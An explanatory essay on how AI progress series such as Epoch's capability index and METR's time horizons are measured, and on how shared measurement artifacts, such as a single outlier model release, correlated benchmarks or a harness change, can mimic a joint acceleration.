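# Common-mode artifacts that mimic a joint break in AI progress series

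## How AI progress is measured and what a joint break is

Researchers track AI progress with series, which are measures followed over time, such as the best score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) or the number of models that companies release each year. A break is a date at which a series changes its level or rate of growth. A joint break occurs when several series break at about the same date. Observers tend to read a joint break as a real change, meaning a lasting change in the level or growth of AI capability. It can also be a common-mode artifact, which is a feature of measurement or selection that several series share and that moves them together without any change in the underlying trend. The term comes from engineering, where "common-mode" describes noise that enters both wires of a pair at once.

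One disputed joint break dates from 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, found strong evidence of a speed-up in the group's own capability index and in the "time horizon", a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI had estimated a speed-up of 90% in the index from April 2024 and of 40% in the time horizon from October 2024. The second measure adds a good deal of evidence if it is independent of the first, but little if the two share a fault, as Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues they may. Which is the case depends on how each measure works.

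### Four kinds of series

The simplest series is the score on a single benchmark, usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark stays useful for only one to three years. Models from 2020 and 2026 therefore share few benchmarks on which both score above 0% and below 100%.

Combined indices get around this by linking many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks to estimate one number for each model. A model doesn't have to be tested on all of them, because results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a newer one link the two.

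Time horizons express a model's capability as a length of human work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time.

Counts of models, papers, users or events require no scoring. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), for example, reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find such flaws on its own. A count like this presumably rises with both the models' ability and the number of people looking for flaws.

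### The formula behind the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the equation on which the ECI rests:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the fraction of a benchmark that a model gets right. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Since σ(0) is 0.5, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's discrimination, α, is how steeply the score rises as capability rises.

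Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, D = 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a discrimination of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has 0.21. By the formula, a model with C = 150 should score σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. A model with C = 145 should score 49% and 48%, respectively. So the same five points of capability add 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

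Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all of them together. Scores near the middle of the curve therefore determine capability much more precisely than scores near the top. In a toy model in the essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, locates a model to within 0.75 ECI points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within 4. Because all the values are fitted together, new data can also change an old model's ECI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had an ECI of 125.80 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis and has 126.19 in an Epoch AI table that uses data from September 2026.

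The zero and the unit of the ECI scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) to 150. Neither an ECI of 150 nor a slope of 15 points a year therefore means anything by itself, but a doubling of the slope does mean faster progress, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

### The formula behind the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave 13 models 170 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to around 30 hours. For each model they fitted this curve:

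P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

P(success) is the probability that the model completes a task. For most tasks, the human task time t is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. The horizon h is the task time at which the model has a 50% chance of success, because log h − log t is zero when t = h. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Each model has its own β, whereas α in the ECI is specific to each benchmark.

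If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula reduces to h/(h + t). A model with a horizon h of 60 minutes then completes a 60-minute task half the time, a 15-minute task with probability 60/75, or 80%, and a four-hour task with probability 60/300, or 20%. These numbers are invented, but they are close to what Kwa and colleagues report for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, which has a horizon of 59 minutes for 50% success and around 15 minutes for 80%. If a successor has the same β and twice the horizon, 120 minutes, its chance on the four-hour task less than doubles, from 20% to 33%.

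METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a one-hour horizon as a measure of task difficulty, and notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works alone for an hour.

Epoch's and METR's formulas are nearly the same. Each takes the difference between a number for the model and a number for the test's difficulty, multiplies it by a steepness and applies the logistic function. They differ mainly in that Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures it by how long people take to complete the task. Their results also agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation between models (R² = 0.85).

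Neither formula has a term for the circumstances of the test, so anything else that moves the scores ends up in C or h. Most of these problems involve saturation, contamination, the harness or inclusion rules. Saturation means that scores are so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. METR tries to reduce this risk by keeping most of its tasks private. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits that testers use to run a model. Epoch AI uses consistent settings for its own tests but also includes outside scores, for which the harness often varies from model to model. An inclusion rule determines which models, tests or events a database counts. For example, Epoch currently requires a model to have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

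### Frontier series

Analysts usually measure the pace of AI with a frontier series, the best score achieved so far at each date. They leave out most models because a small or cheap model that scores poorly doesn't mean the field has gone backwards. In its earlier analysis of 149 models, Epoch fitted its trend only to the 17 that set a record when they came out.

A frontier series tracks the highest score to date, so it can never fall. It rises when a model sets a record and stays flat in between. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 set a record of 126.19 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus set the next one, 126.51, in February 2024. A later version of GPT-4 scored 125.98 between those dates, which didn't change the series. Because each rise depends on one model and there are 17 rises in four years, a single score can matter a good deal.

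### Spikes, level shifts and changes of slope

A series can depart from its trend in several ways, and they mean different things. The invented series below grows by 2 points a quarter, and the three versions that follow it change after quarter 4.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| One-off spike | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 114 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
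| Level shift | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 114 | 116 | 118 | 120 |
| Change of slope | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 110 | 114 | 118 | 122 |

After a spike, the series returns to its old path. After a level shift, it stays 6 points higher but grows no faster than before. After a change of slope, it grows by 4 points a quarter instead of 2, and the gap to the old path widens for as long as the new rate lasts. The difference is large for a forecast. Eight quarters later, at quarter 16, the series is still 6 points above the old path after a level shift, but 24 points above it after a change of slope.

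A spike, a level shift and a change of slope are hard to tell apart early on. In quarter 5 the spike and the level shift are both at 114, and only the next measurement separates them. In quarter 7 the level shift and the change of slope are both at 118, so comparing only that quarter with quarter 4 shows the same 12-point gain for both. A frontier series makes this worse because it cannot fall, so the spike becomes a jump followed by a plateau (106, 114, 114, 114, 114). Real data may also mix the types. The description that performed best in Epoch's 2026 report combined a one-off jump with a steeper slope.

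Comparing slopes assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch says this is true of the ECI, at least in theory, so going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. Lewis disagrees. He argues that the scale's spacing comes from assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, only shifted and stretched, and that other curves could fit the scores just as well. Lizka Vaintrob argues more broadly in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so speed-ups and turning points in them may reflect the choice of tasks. If they are right, a series can bend because it has reached a part of the scale where each point takes less progress to gain.

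Vaintrob is less worried about time horizons, because a minute is a fixed unit, but the size of an advance still depends on the choice of axis. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. In minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, yet it was about 1.3 doublings. METR and Epoch fit their trends to the logarithm of the horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line and a break is a change in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues put the average doubling time at 212 days between 2019 and early 2025.

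### How analysts fit a breakpoint

To locate a break, an analyst picks a candidate date, fits one straight line to the points before it and another to the points after it, and adds up the squared distances between the points and the lines. The analyst repeats this for many other dates and keeps the one with the smallest total. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for the ECI, excluding the first and last tenth of the period, where too few points would remain on one side. It also required the two lines to meet at the candidate date.

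The method works best on the change-of-slope row of the table. A single line through all eight points has a total squared error of 10.5. The error falls to 4.6 with two lines that meet at quarter 6, to 1.8 with two that meet at quarter 5, and to zero with two that meet at quarter 4, so the method places the break at quarter 4.

Two lines can always fit the data at least as well as one, so a lower error alone does not prove a break. Analysts therefore penalize the two-line model for its extra parameters. Epoch counted two parameters for the single line and four for the pair, and accepted the break only because the fit improved by more than the penalty.

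Lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump, however, so on the level-shift row the same search finds changes that didn't happen. Among whole quarters, a speed-up at quarter 3 and a slowdown at quarter 6 tie for the smallest error, 15.1, which is hardly better than the 17.1 of a single line. For its 2026 report, Epoch added a version with two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for the rest. This version allows a jump as well as a new slope.

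The break date that the search selects is also only an estimate. When Epoch repeated its search on resampled data, 90% of the dates for the ECI break fell between March 2023 and August 2024, a span of 17 months. The time horizon break, in October 2024, falls just outside that span, but its date is uncertain too. Two series can therefore break at "about the same date" without having changed in the same half-year.

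## Why several series can break together without any change in AI

When one measure of AI progress speeds up, checking it against another doesn't rule out a common-mode artifact, which would also make the two agree. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the speed-up in METR's measure, grants that it could come from METR's choice of tasks, and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index as a "sanity check". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise describes the 2024 break in the index as consistent with METR's.

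A common-mode artifact affects at least two series, moves them at about the same date, and would have moved them even if AI capability had continued on its earlier trend. A fault in a single benchmark doesn't qualify, and neither do two unrelated faults that coincide by chance. The usual sources are one exceptional model, benchmarks that saturate or leak together, a new inclusion rule, and a new harness or set of tasks.

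### Common-mode errors in electronics and satellite positioning

In electronics, a pair of wires can carry a signal as the difference between their voltages. If the wires are at 3 volts and 1 volt, and interference adds 5 volts to both, they rise to 8 and 6 volts, but the difference is still 2 volts. A real differential amplifier passes on this difference and suppresses nearly all of the voltage the wires have in common.

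Geodesists, who measure the shape and movement of the Earth, have the same problem with satellite positioning. In *Spatio-temporal filtering for determination of common mode error in regional GNSS networks*, Bogusz, Gruszczynski and colleagues (2015) studied five years of daily positions from 83 fixed receivers, nearly all in Poland. Errors in the assumed satellite orbits, the assumed orientation of the Earth or the atmospheric models can shift the measured positions of all these receivers on the same day. To remove the shared error, they removed each receiver's trend and seasonal cycle, averaged what was left across the receivers for each day, and subtracted that average from each receiver's data.

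Subtracting the shared part is safe only if it contains nothing of interest. *Seasonal glacier and snow loading in Svalbard recovered from geodetic observations* (2021) used one station, on Bear Island, to estimate the common error for Svalbard. The changing weight of snow and ice also moves the ground at that station, and subtracting its record would have removed this movement too, so the analysis first took a modelled estimate of the movement out of the record. *Seismic swarms unveil the mechanisms driving shallow slow slip dynamics* (2024) studied a fault in Chile that slid slowly for some weeks in 2023. It estimated the common error from 13 stations more than 200 km away, which the fault could not have moved. Without this correction, the slip would have looked larger than it was.

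Shared error is harder to remove from AI series than from either of these. In a pair of wires the signal is the difference between the two, and the signal from a fault appears at nearby stations, so whatever all the readings share is mostly error. A change in AI capability should appear in every series, so subtracting the common part would also remove the change the analyst wants to measure. A station far from the fault can be used to estimate the shared error, but no benchmark is similarly unaffected by AI progress.

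### A model of a joint break

The problem is easier to see in an equation:

y(i,t) = trend(i) + λ(i)·capability(t) + δ(i)·artifact(t) + noise(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the value of series i at time t, and trend(i) is the straight line the series followed before the suspected break. capability(t) is how far AI capability has moved from its earlier path, so it is zero until that path changes. The sensitivity λ(i) is the number of points series i gains for each unit of capability(t). artifact(t) is the size of the shared distortion, and δ(i) is the sensitivity of series i to it. The noise is whatever affects only one series at one time.

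If three series have λ = 1, 2 and 0.5, a 4-unit jump in capability raises them by 4, 8 and 2 points. If capability instead stays on its old path and an artifact of size 4 appears, with δ = 1, 2 and 0.5, the series rise by the same amounts.

This happens whenever the δ's are proportional to the λ's. If δ(i) = k·λ(i) for every series, the two middle terms of the equation combine into

λ(i)·[capability(t) + k·artifact(t)]

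and the data contain only the sum in the brackets. With k = 1, a sum of 4 could be 4 units of capability and no artifact, the reverse, or 3 units of one and 1 of the other. Better statistics can't divide it. A fourth series with the same proportion gives only another reading of the same sum, and a longer run of data doesn't help either, because the artifact may persist for as long as a real change would.

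There is reason to expect something close to exact proportionality. Scores on a benchmark with high discrimination change strongly in response to anything that makes models more likely to succeed, whether a better model or a more generous time limit. A single exceptional model produces exact proportionality, because it affects each series through its capability.

When the δ's are not proportional to the λ's, the series contain some evidence of the artifact. If the three series rise by 4, 8 and 0 points, a change in capability alone can't explain the pattern, because the third series should have risen by 2. To notice this, the analyst must know the λ's from an earlier period with no artifact. Even then, the analyst can conclude only that something else moved or that capability is not a single quantity, and can't tell how much of the rise in the first two series is real.

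### The same problem in educational testing

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, have worked on this problem for decades, because the questions on a test may not work the same way for each group of people they compare. Wallin and Huang (2026) review the field in *Differential Item Functioning* and set out the central proof. In their model, the log-odds of a correct answer are aθ + d + δ, where θ is the person's ability, a is the discrimination of the question, d sets how easy it is, and δ is an extra advantage that one group has on that question. Adding a number c to the ability of everyone in that group and subtracting a·c from the group's δ on every question leaves the predicted answers unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether the group is more able or the questions favour it.

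The proof also applies to the ECI if we treat benchmarks as the questions and all models tested after a certain date as the group. Suppose that new test software, rather than a better model, raises scores from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. These are the gains the ECI formula predicts for a 5-point increase in capability, so the fit will show that increase. If the software had instead added 10 percentage points to both scores, they would have implied different capabilities, about 150 for WeirdML and about 147 for ARC-AGI.

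Educational testing resolves the ambiguity with an anchor, a question known from outside the data to work equally well for both groups. An example from Wallin and Huang shows the effect of choosing the wrong anchor. Of five questions with equal discrimination, three are unbiased and two favour one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 units of log-odds. If an analyst mistakes the question with the 0.8 bias for an anchor, they overestimate that group's ability by 0.8, and the three unbiased questions appear to be biased against it. This incorrect account fits the answers exactly as well as the true one.

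Analysts without an anchor can assume that most questions are sound and choose the shift that leaves the smallest total bias, which is the median. In the example the median is zero, and the method gives the right answer. But a common-mode artifact affects many series by definition. If four of the five questions had favoured the group by 0.8, the median would have been 0.8, and analysts would have mistaken the whole artifact for ability.

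Methods for detecting breaks have a similar limit. Tveten and colleagues' *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data* (2020), which grew out of monitoring sensors on an industrial pump, found that allowing for correlation between series usually helps to detect a change. But a change of similar size in many positively correlated series can become harder to detect, presumably because it looks just like a large movement in the noise they share.

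Analysts need information from outside the series to tell an artifact from a real change. One example is a bridge run, which tests the same models under both the old and the new method.

### What AI series share

The series that analysts compare have a good deal in common, including many of the models they cover. Only a few companies release models that set records. Epoch AI prioritizes their leading releases for testing, and METR also concentrates on frontier models. A single unusual release can therefore raise the ECI, the time horizon and a dozen benchmark records within weeks.

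The series also share benchmarks. In 2025 Ho and colleagues could still use METR's time horizons as an outside check on their capability scores. Epoch AI's current list of ECI inputs has 59 benchmarks, more than the 41 in its overview, and includes both METR's time horizons and WeirdML. One input out of 59 is unlikely to move the index far, but the time horizons are no longer a separate check on the current ECI. The ECI overlaps more with the index of mathematical ability that Epoch AI built for its 2026 report on acceleration, because most of the benchmarks in that index come from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the OTIS Mock AIME, which are all ECI inputs.

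The index also depends on the models that link old benchmarks to new ones. Ho and colleagues fitted their model to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. An error in the linking models' scores shifts all the estimates on the far side of the link.

Many of the scores also share a harness. Epoch AI runs its own tests with one software framework, Inspect, so a single change of settings can affect all of them. The effect can be large. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch measured 55% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with the 65% reported at its release, and attributes the gap to differences in settings.

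Finally, the same people select, fund and analyse many of these measures. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a post by the benchmark's creator, METR supports WeirdML and Epoch includes it in both its benchmark collection and the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic's AECI uses Epoch's method and adds the company's internal benchmarks. A flaw in the method would therefore affect both indices, even if every underlying score were correct.

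### Ten correlated series are worth about two

Shared causes make the errors of different series correlate, and this reduces what an analyst gains by averaging them. Suppose that N series each fluctuate around their trends with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, then dividing by N².

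If ten series are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of their average is 0.10σ². If ρ = 0.5, the variance is (0.5 + 0.05)σ², or 0.55σ², so the ten series contain only as much information as 1/0.55, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more series would barely help, because a larger N shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Even with infinitely many series, the variance would be 0.5σ², the same as for two independent ones.

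An analyst who ignores the correlation will find too many breaks. For a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the analyst calls a break when the average departs from its trend by more than 1.96 × √0.10, or 0.62, in units of σ. But the true standard deviation of the average is √0.55, or 0.74, so the threshold is only 0.84 standard deviations from zero. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, they exceed this about 40% of the time, and half of those false alarms look like speed-ups. Much weaker correlations also do harm:

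| Correlation ρ between ten series | Variance of the average | Equivalent independent series | False alarms in a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | 10 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.19σ² | 5.3 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 0.28σ² | 3.6 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.55σ² | 1.8 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.82σ² | 1.2 | 49% |

Shared errors also limit how precisely analysts can date a break. Casini and Perron's *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) reports that when many series have independent errors and break together, analysts can date the break much more precisely than they could from one series. When strong common factors drive the errors, adding series no longer improves precision in this way.

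The ρ in the formula refers only to fluctuations around the trend, so the high published correlations between benchmarks do not measure it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variance in the scores of frontier models. Both figures compare the levels of different models, which agree largely because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations.

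The difference can be large. Bogusz and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between the Polish stations in the raw data, mostly because the stations sit on the same moving plate and go through the same seasons. After they removed trends and seasons, the correlations were at most about 0.5. For AI, *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) does part of this for 12 tests of how well models understand physical scenes. It attributes roughly half of the agreement between the tests to general capability and the rest to other causes. Those causes could include shared measurement problems, but also skills that only some of the tests need, so a value of 0.5 for AI series is an illustration rather than an estimate.

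### How much agreement proves when an artifact is possible

The variance formula describes fluctuations that are always present. An artifact such as a change of test software occurs rarely, but when it does, it shifts all the series at once. Its effect is easier to see with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

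Suppose the probability that two series both break is 0.8 if AI has changed, and that each breaks by chance with probability 0.05 if it hasn't. If the chance breaks are independent, the probability of both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.0025 = 320, which is very strong evidence of a change.

Suppose there is also a 0.1 probability that a shared artifact moves both series. Without a real change, the two then break together with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0025, or about 0.102, and the likelihood ratio drops to about 8. If an observer initially gave a real change a 10% chance, the joint break raises this to 97% when artifacts are impossible, but only to 46% when they have a probability of 0.1.

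Adding more series barely strengthens the evidence for a change in AI. With three series, the probability that all three break by coincidence falls to about 0.0001, but the probability of the artifact is still 0.1, so the likelihood ratio stays below 0.8/0.1 = 8 however many series break together. Evidence about the artifact helps far more. If a check lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.01, the likelihood ratio for the original two series rises from about 8 to 64.

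*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same floor on error rates in cryptography. Software often tests whether a number is prime by repeating a check that wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so after k rounds the error rate should be at most 4^(−k). But after the program has been in memory for a month, there is a probability of about 2.6 × 10^(−13) that a stray bit error has made it accept every number. More rounds cannot reduce the error rate below this figure, which is far above the usual target of 2^(−128).

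They also showed that further agreement can weaken a case. In their model of police line-ups, one line-up in 10,000 is so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Honest witnesses often fail to recognise the culprit, so a long run of unanimous identifications suggests a biased line-up, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

A break shared by many AI series could be weaker evidence of a real change than a break shared by two, since a real change is unlikely to show up in all of them. If it moves each series with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, it moves both of two series 81% of the time but all ten of ten only 35% of the time. If an artifact that always moves all ten has probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio favoring a real change falls from about 8 for two series to 3.5 for ten. These probabilities are invented, and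 the 0.1 matters most. An analyst who has just replaced the test software should set it much higher, and one who has changed nothing could set it lower.

### Borderline cases

Whether something counts as an artifact depends on the claim the series are meant to support. The same event can refute one claim about AI progress and leave another intact.

Scores can jump when testers raise the token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model may read and write during a task. Suppose an old model scores 40% with a small budget and 42% with a large one, while a new model scores 45% and 65%. A tester who switched from the small budget to the large one between the two models would record a gain of 25 points, compared with 5 points if the budget had stayed small. It would be wrong to report the 25 points as improvement at a constant budget. The best obtainable result did rise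 sharply, though, because the old model could barely use the extra tokens. If the old model had scored 60% with the large budget, most of the recorded gain would have been an artifact by either measure.

The ECI comes closer to measuring the best obtainable result, because Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. A break in the index could therefore reflect higher spending per task as well as better models. For 2024, dates alone can't separate the two because, according to Epoch AI, computing power per answer, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and the use of written-out reasoning all increased over the same few months.

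Training aimed at benchmark-like tasks is harder to classify. The three series in which Epoch found a speed-up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and companies have concentrated their training. Its fourth series, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If a model trained this way can solve new problems of the same kind, it has really improved at mathematics or programming. But if progress on tasks outside the targeted fields stayed on its old trend, the claim that AI in general has sped up would be false. If the gains disappear on new problems, the training taught the model the tests rather than the skill, and the claim of faster progress in mathematics or programming is false too.

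The last case is a real leap by one laboratory. Suppose the record has been rising by 2 points a quarter, and one company releases a model 6 points above the trend. Every series that includes the model jumps. The scores are correct and the best available model has improved abruptly, but the jump does not show that the field is now progressing faster. If the other companies stay on the old path and the leader releases nothing better, the record will be flat for about three quarters until the old trend catches up. In that case, the joint break is a common-mode artifact when used to measure the field's pace, because a frontier series records only the best model. If the leader instead keeps its 6-point advantage and goes on improving at the old rate, the break is a real level shift, but growth is no faster than before.

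## One outlier release

When a laboratory releases a leading model, testers run it on nearly every benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, contains scores on 15 capability benchmarks and a new value for the AECI. METR tested an early version in March and added the result to its time horizon chart on 8 May. Charts of AI progress usually date a score by the model's release, not the test, so all these results land on one date. If the model is unusually good for its time, every series that includes it jumps on that date. The seventeen series still gain only one new observation of how fast models are improving, because they all add the same model.

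### Why a spike becomes a plateau

A frontier series cannot fall, so after a spike it stays flat until the trend catches up. If a model is ω points above a trend that rises by g points a year, the series stays flat for ω/g years.

An outlier's effect on a fitted trend depends on when in the period it falls. Suppose ordinary models improve by 2 points a quarter, from 100 to 114 over eight quarters. If the first model is 6 points above that trend, the frontier is 106, 106, 106, 106, 108, 110, 112, 114. Progress appears to stall and then speed up, although the underlying pace never changed, because the outlier makes the old trend look too slow. If the last model is 6 points above the trend instead, the frontier climbs steadily to 112 and then jumps to 120. This also looks like a speed-up, because the outlier makes the new trend look too fast. GPT-4 is the first point in Epoch AI's current trend,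 and Mythos Preview was the last point in Anthropic's when the company reported a bend.

### Telling an outlier from a level shift

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, call a one-off spike an additive outlier. They place a temporary change between this and a level shift. Its effect starts at size ω and shrinks by a constant factor δ at each step. With ω = 6 and their recommended δ of 0.7, the effect is 6, then 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1. This might describe a company's lead that rivals gradually erode.

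Chen and Liu point out that if the unusual observation is the last one, the estimate of ω is the same for every outlier type, so the type cannot be identified from the data.

A simple calculation shows how many later releases an analyst needs. Suppose the old trend is well known and ordinary models scatter around it with standard deviation s. After an additive outlier, the next k models should lie on the old trend on average. After a level shift, they should lie ω above it. The average of k models has a standard deviation of s/√k, so an analyst who draws the line halfway, at ω/2, gets the wrong answer with probability

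Φ(−ω√k / 2s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep this below 5%, k must be at least 10.8(s/ω)².

| Size of the jump (ω) | Chance of error after one later release | Later releases needed for an error below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 31% | 11 |
| 2 standard deviations | 16% | 3 |
| 3 standard deviations | 7% | 2 |
| 4 standard deviations | 2% | 1 |

The record-setting reasoning models in the ECI scatter around their trend by about 1.2 points. With that much noise, one later release is enough to classify a 6-point jump, but a 2.4-point jump takes three.

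The later releases have to include models that set no record. After an additive outlier, ordinary models fall below the frontier, so a frontier series discards the observations that would show a return to the old trend. The releases must also be comparable with the outlier, because a lower score from a small, cheap model is little evidence of whether the level has shifted for large ones.

### GPT-4 and the slow year before 2024

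In its analysis of ECI data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten non-reasoning models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025, and another to the 13 reasoning models that have set records since September 2024. The first line rises by 6.4 points a year and the second by 14.2, so reasoning models have improved 2.2 times as fast.

This ratio depends heavily on GPT-4. A line through the other nine non-reasoning models rises by 10.8 points a year, which cuts the speed-up from 2.2 times to 1.3. Dropping any one of those nine instead leaves the slope between 5.8 and 6.4 points a year.

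GPT-4 has this influence because of its release date. A model's score affects the slope of the fitted line in proportion to how far its release date is from the average, which is July 2024 for these ten models. GPT-4 came out 16 months before the average date, while GPT-4.5, the next most distant, came out less than eight months after it. Each extra point in GPT-4's score lowers the slope by 0.44 points a year. The score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If it were 120.8 and the other scores stayed the same, the slope would be 8.8 points a year.

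The other nine models lie within 0.9 points of the line fitted to them. Extended back to March 2023, the line is at 116, about 10 points below GPT-4, and it reaches GPT-4's level in February 2024. On this view, ordinary progress was already nearly 11 points a year, and GPT-4 came about 11 months early.

But there are good reasons to keep GPT-4. It was a real model that anyone could pay to use, and a frontier series is supposed to record the best model available. The frontier did stand still, since Claude 3 Opus, which set the next record 352 days later, was only 0.3 points better. Someone who wants to know how fast the best available AI improved in 2023 should therefore keep GPT-4, which shows that it hardly improved. Without GPT-4, the nine remaining models cover only a year, so the claim that the trend was equally steep in 2023 is an extrapolation.

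Redrawing the frontier partly answers this last objection. Removing the original GPT-4 adds three models that it had kept off the frontier: Google's PaLM 2-L (May 2023), the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and an early GPT-4 Turbo that the table dates to January 2024. The slope through these three and the other nine is 10.9 points a year, over a period that begins only two months later than Epoch's. The short window therefore does not explain the steep slope. But two of the three added models are versions of GPT-4, so the redrawn frontier does not show how the field would have developed without it.

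The old trend also depends heavily on its first point or two. Epoch starts with GPT-4 because it considers that model the first genuine frontier model in its standard dataset. LLaMA-65B, which Meta released 18 days earlier, has an ECI of 109.7. Adding it to the original ten models raises the slope from 6.4 to 9.8. Epoch had a reason to leave it out, since better models such as GPT-3.5 already existed. For its earlier analyses, Epoch extended the series back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 was no longer the first point.

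Even without GPT-4, the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024. The ECI evidence for a level shift is therefore more robust than the evidence for a doubling of the slope. This distinction matters for the wider dispute over whether progress sped up in 2024.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its own test for acceleration with Mythos Preview. It calculated the AECI from scores for about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It then took the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models, left out models that did not advance its frontier, and fitted two joined lines to the rest. The slope ratio, which is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's, ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview Anthropic used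 as the break.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, gives the slopes behind these figures. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

One outlier is enough to produce a range like this. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, the company's frontier up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. If nothing else had changed, a break at Opus 4.6 would require the later line to gain the extra 5.8 points in the 61 days (0.167 years) between the two releases. Its slope would be 13.6 + 5.8/0.167, or about 48 points a year, which is 3.6 times the earlier slope. With the break at Opus 4.5, 134 days before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 exactly on the old line, the best-fitting later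 slope would be about 26 points a year, or 1.9 times the earlier slope. The two ratios differ mainly because the breakpoint determines how much time the same jump is spread over.

Anthropic checked the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This check is useful because a method that overrates the newest model would produce a bend at the end of the series every time. The main weakness Anthropic names is the choice of benchmarks. Few of them are hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its score has a wide margin of error, and another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered it.

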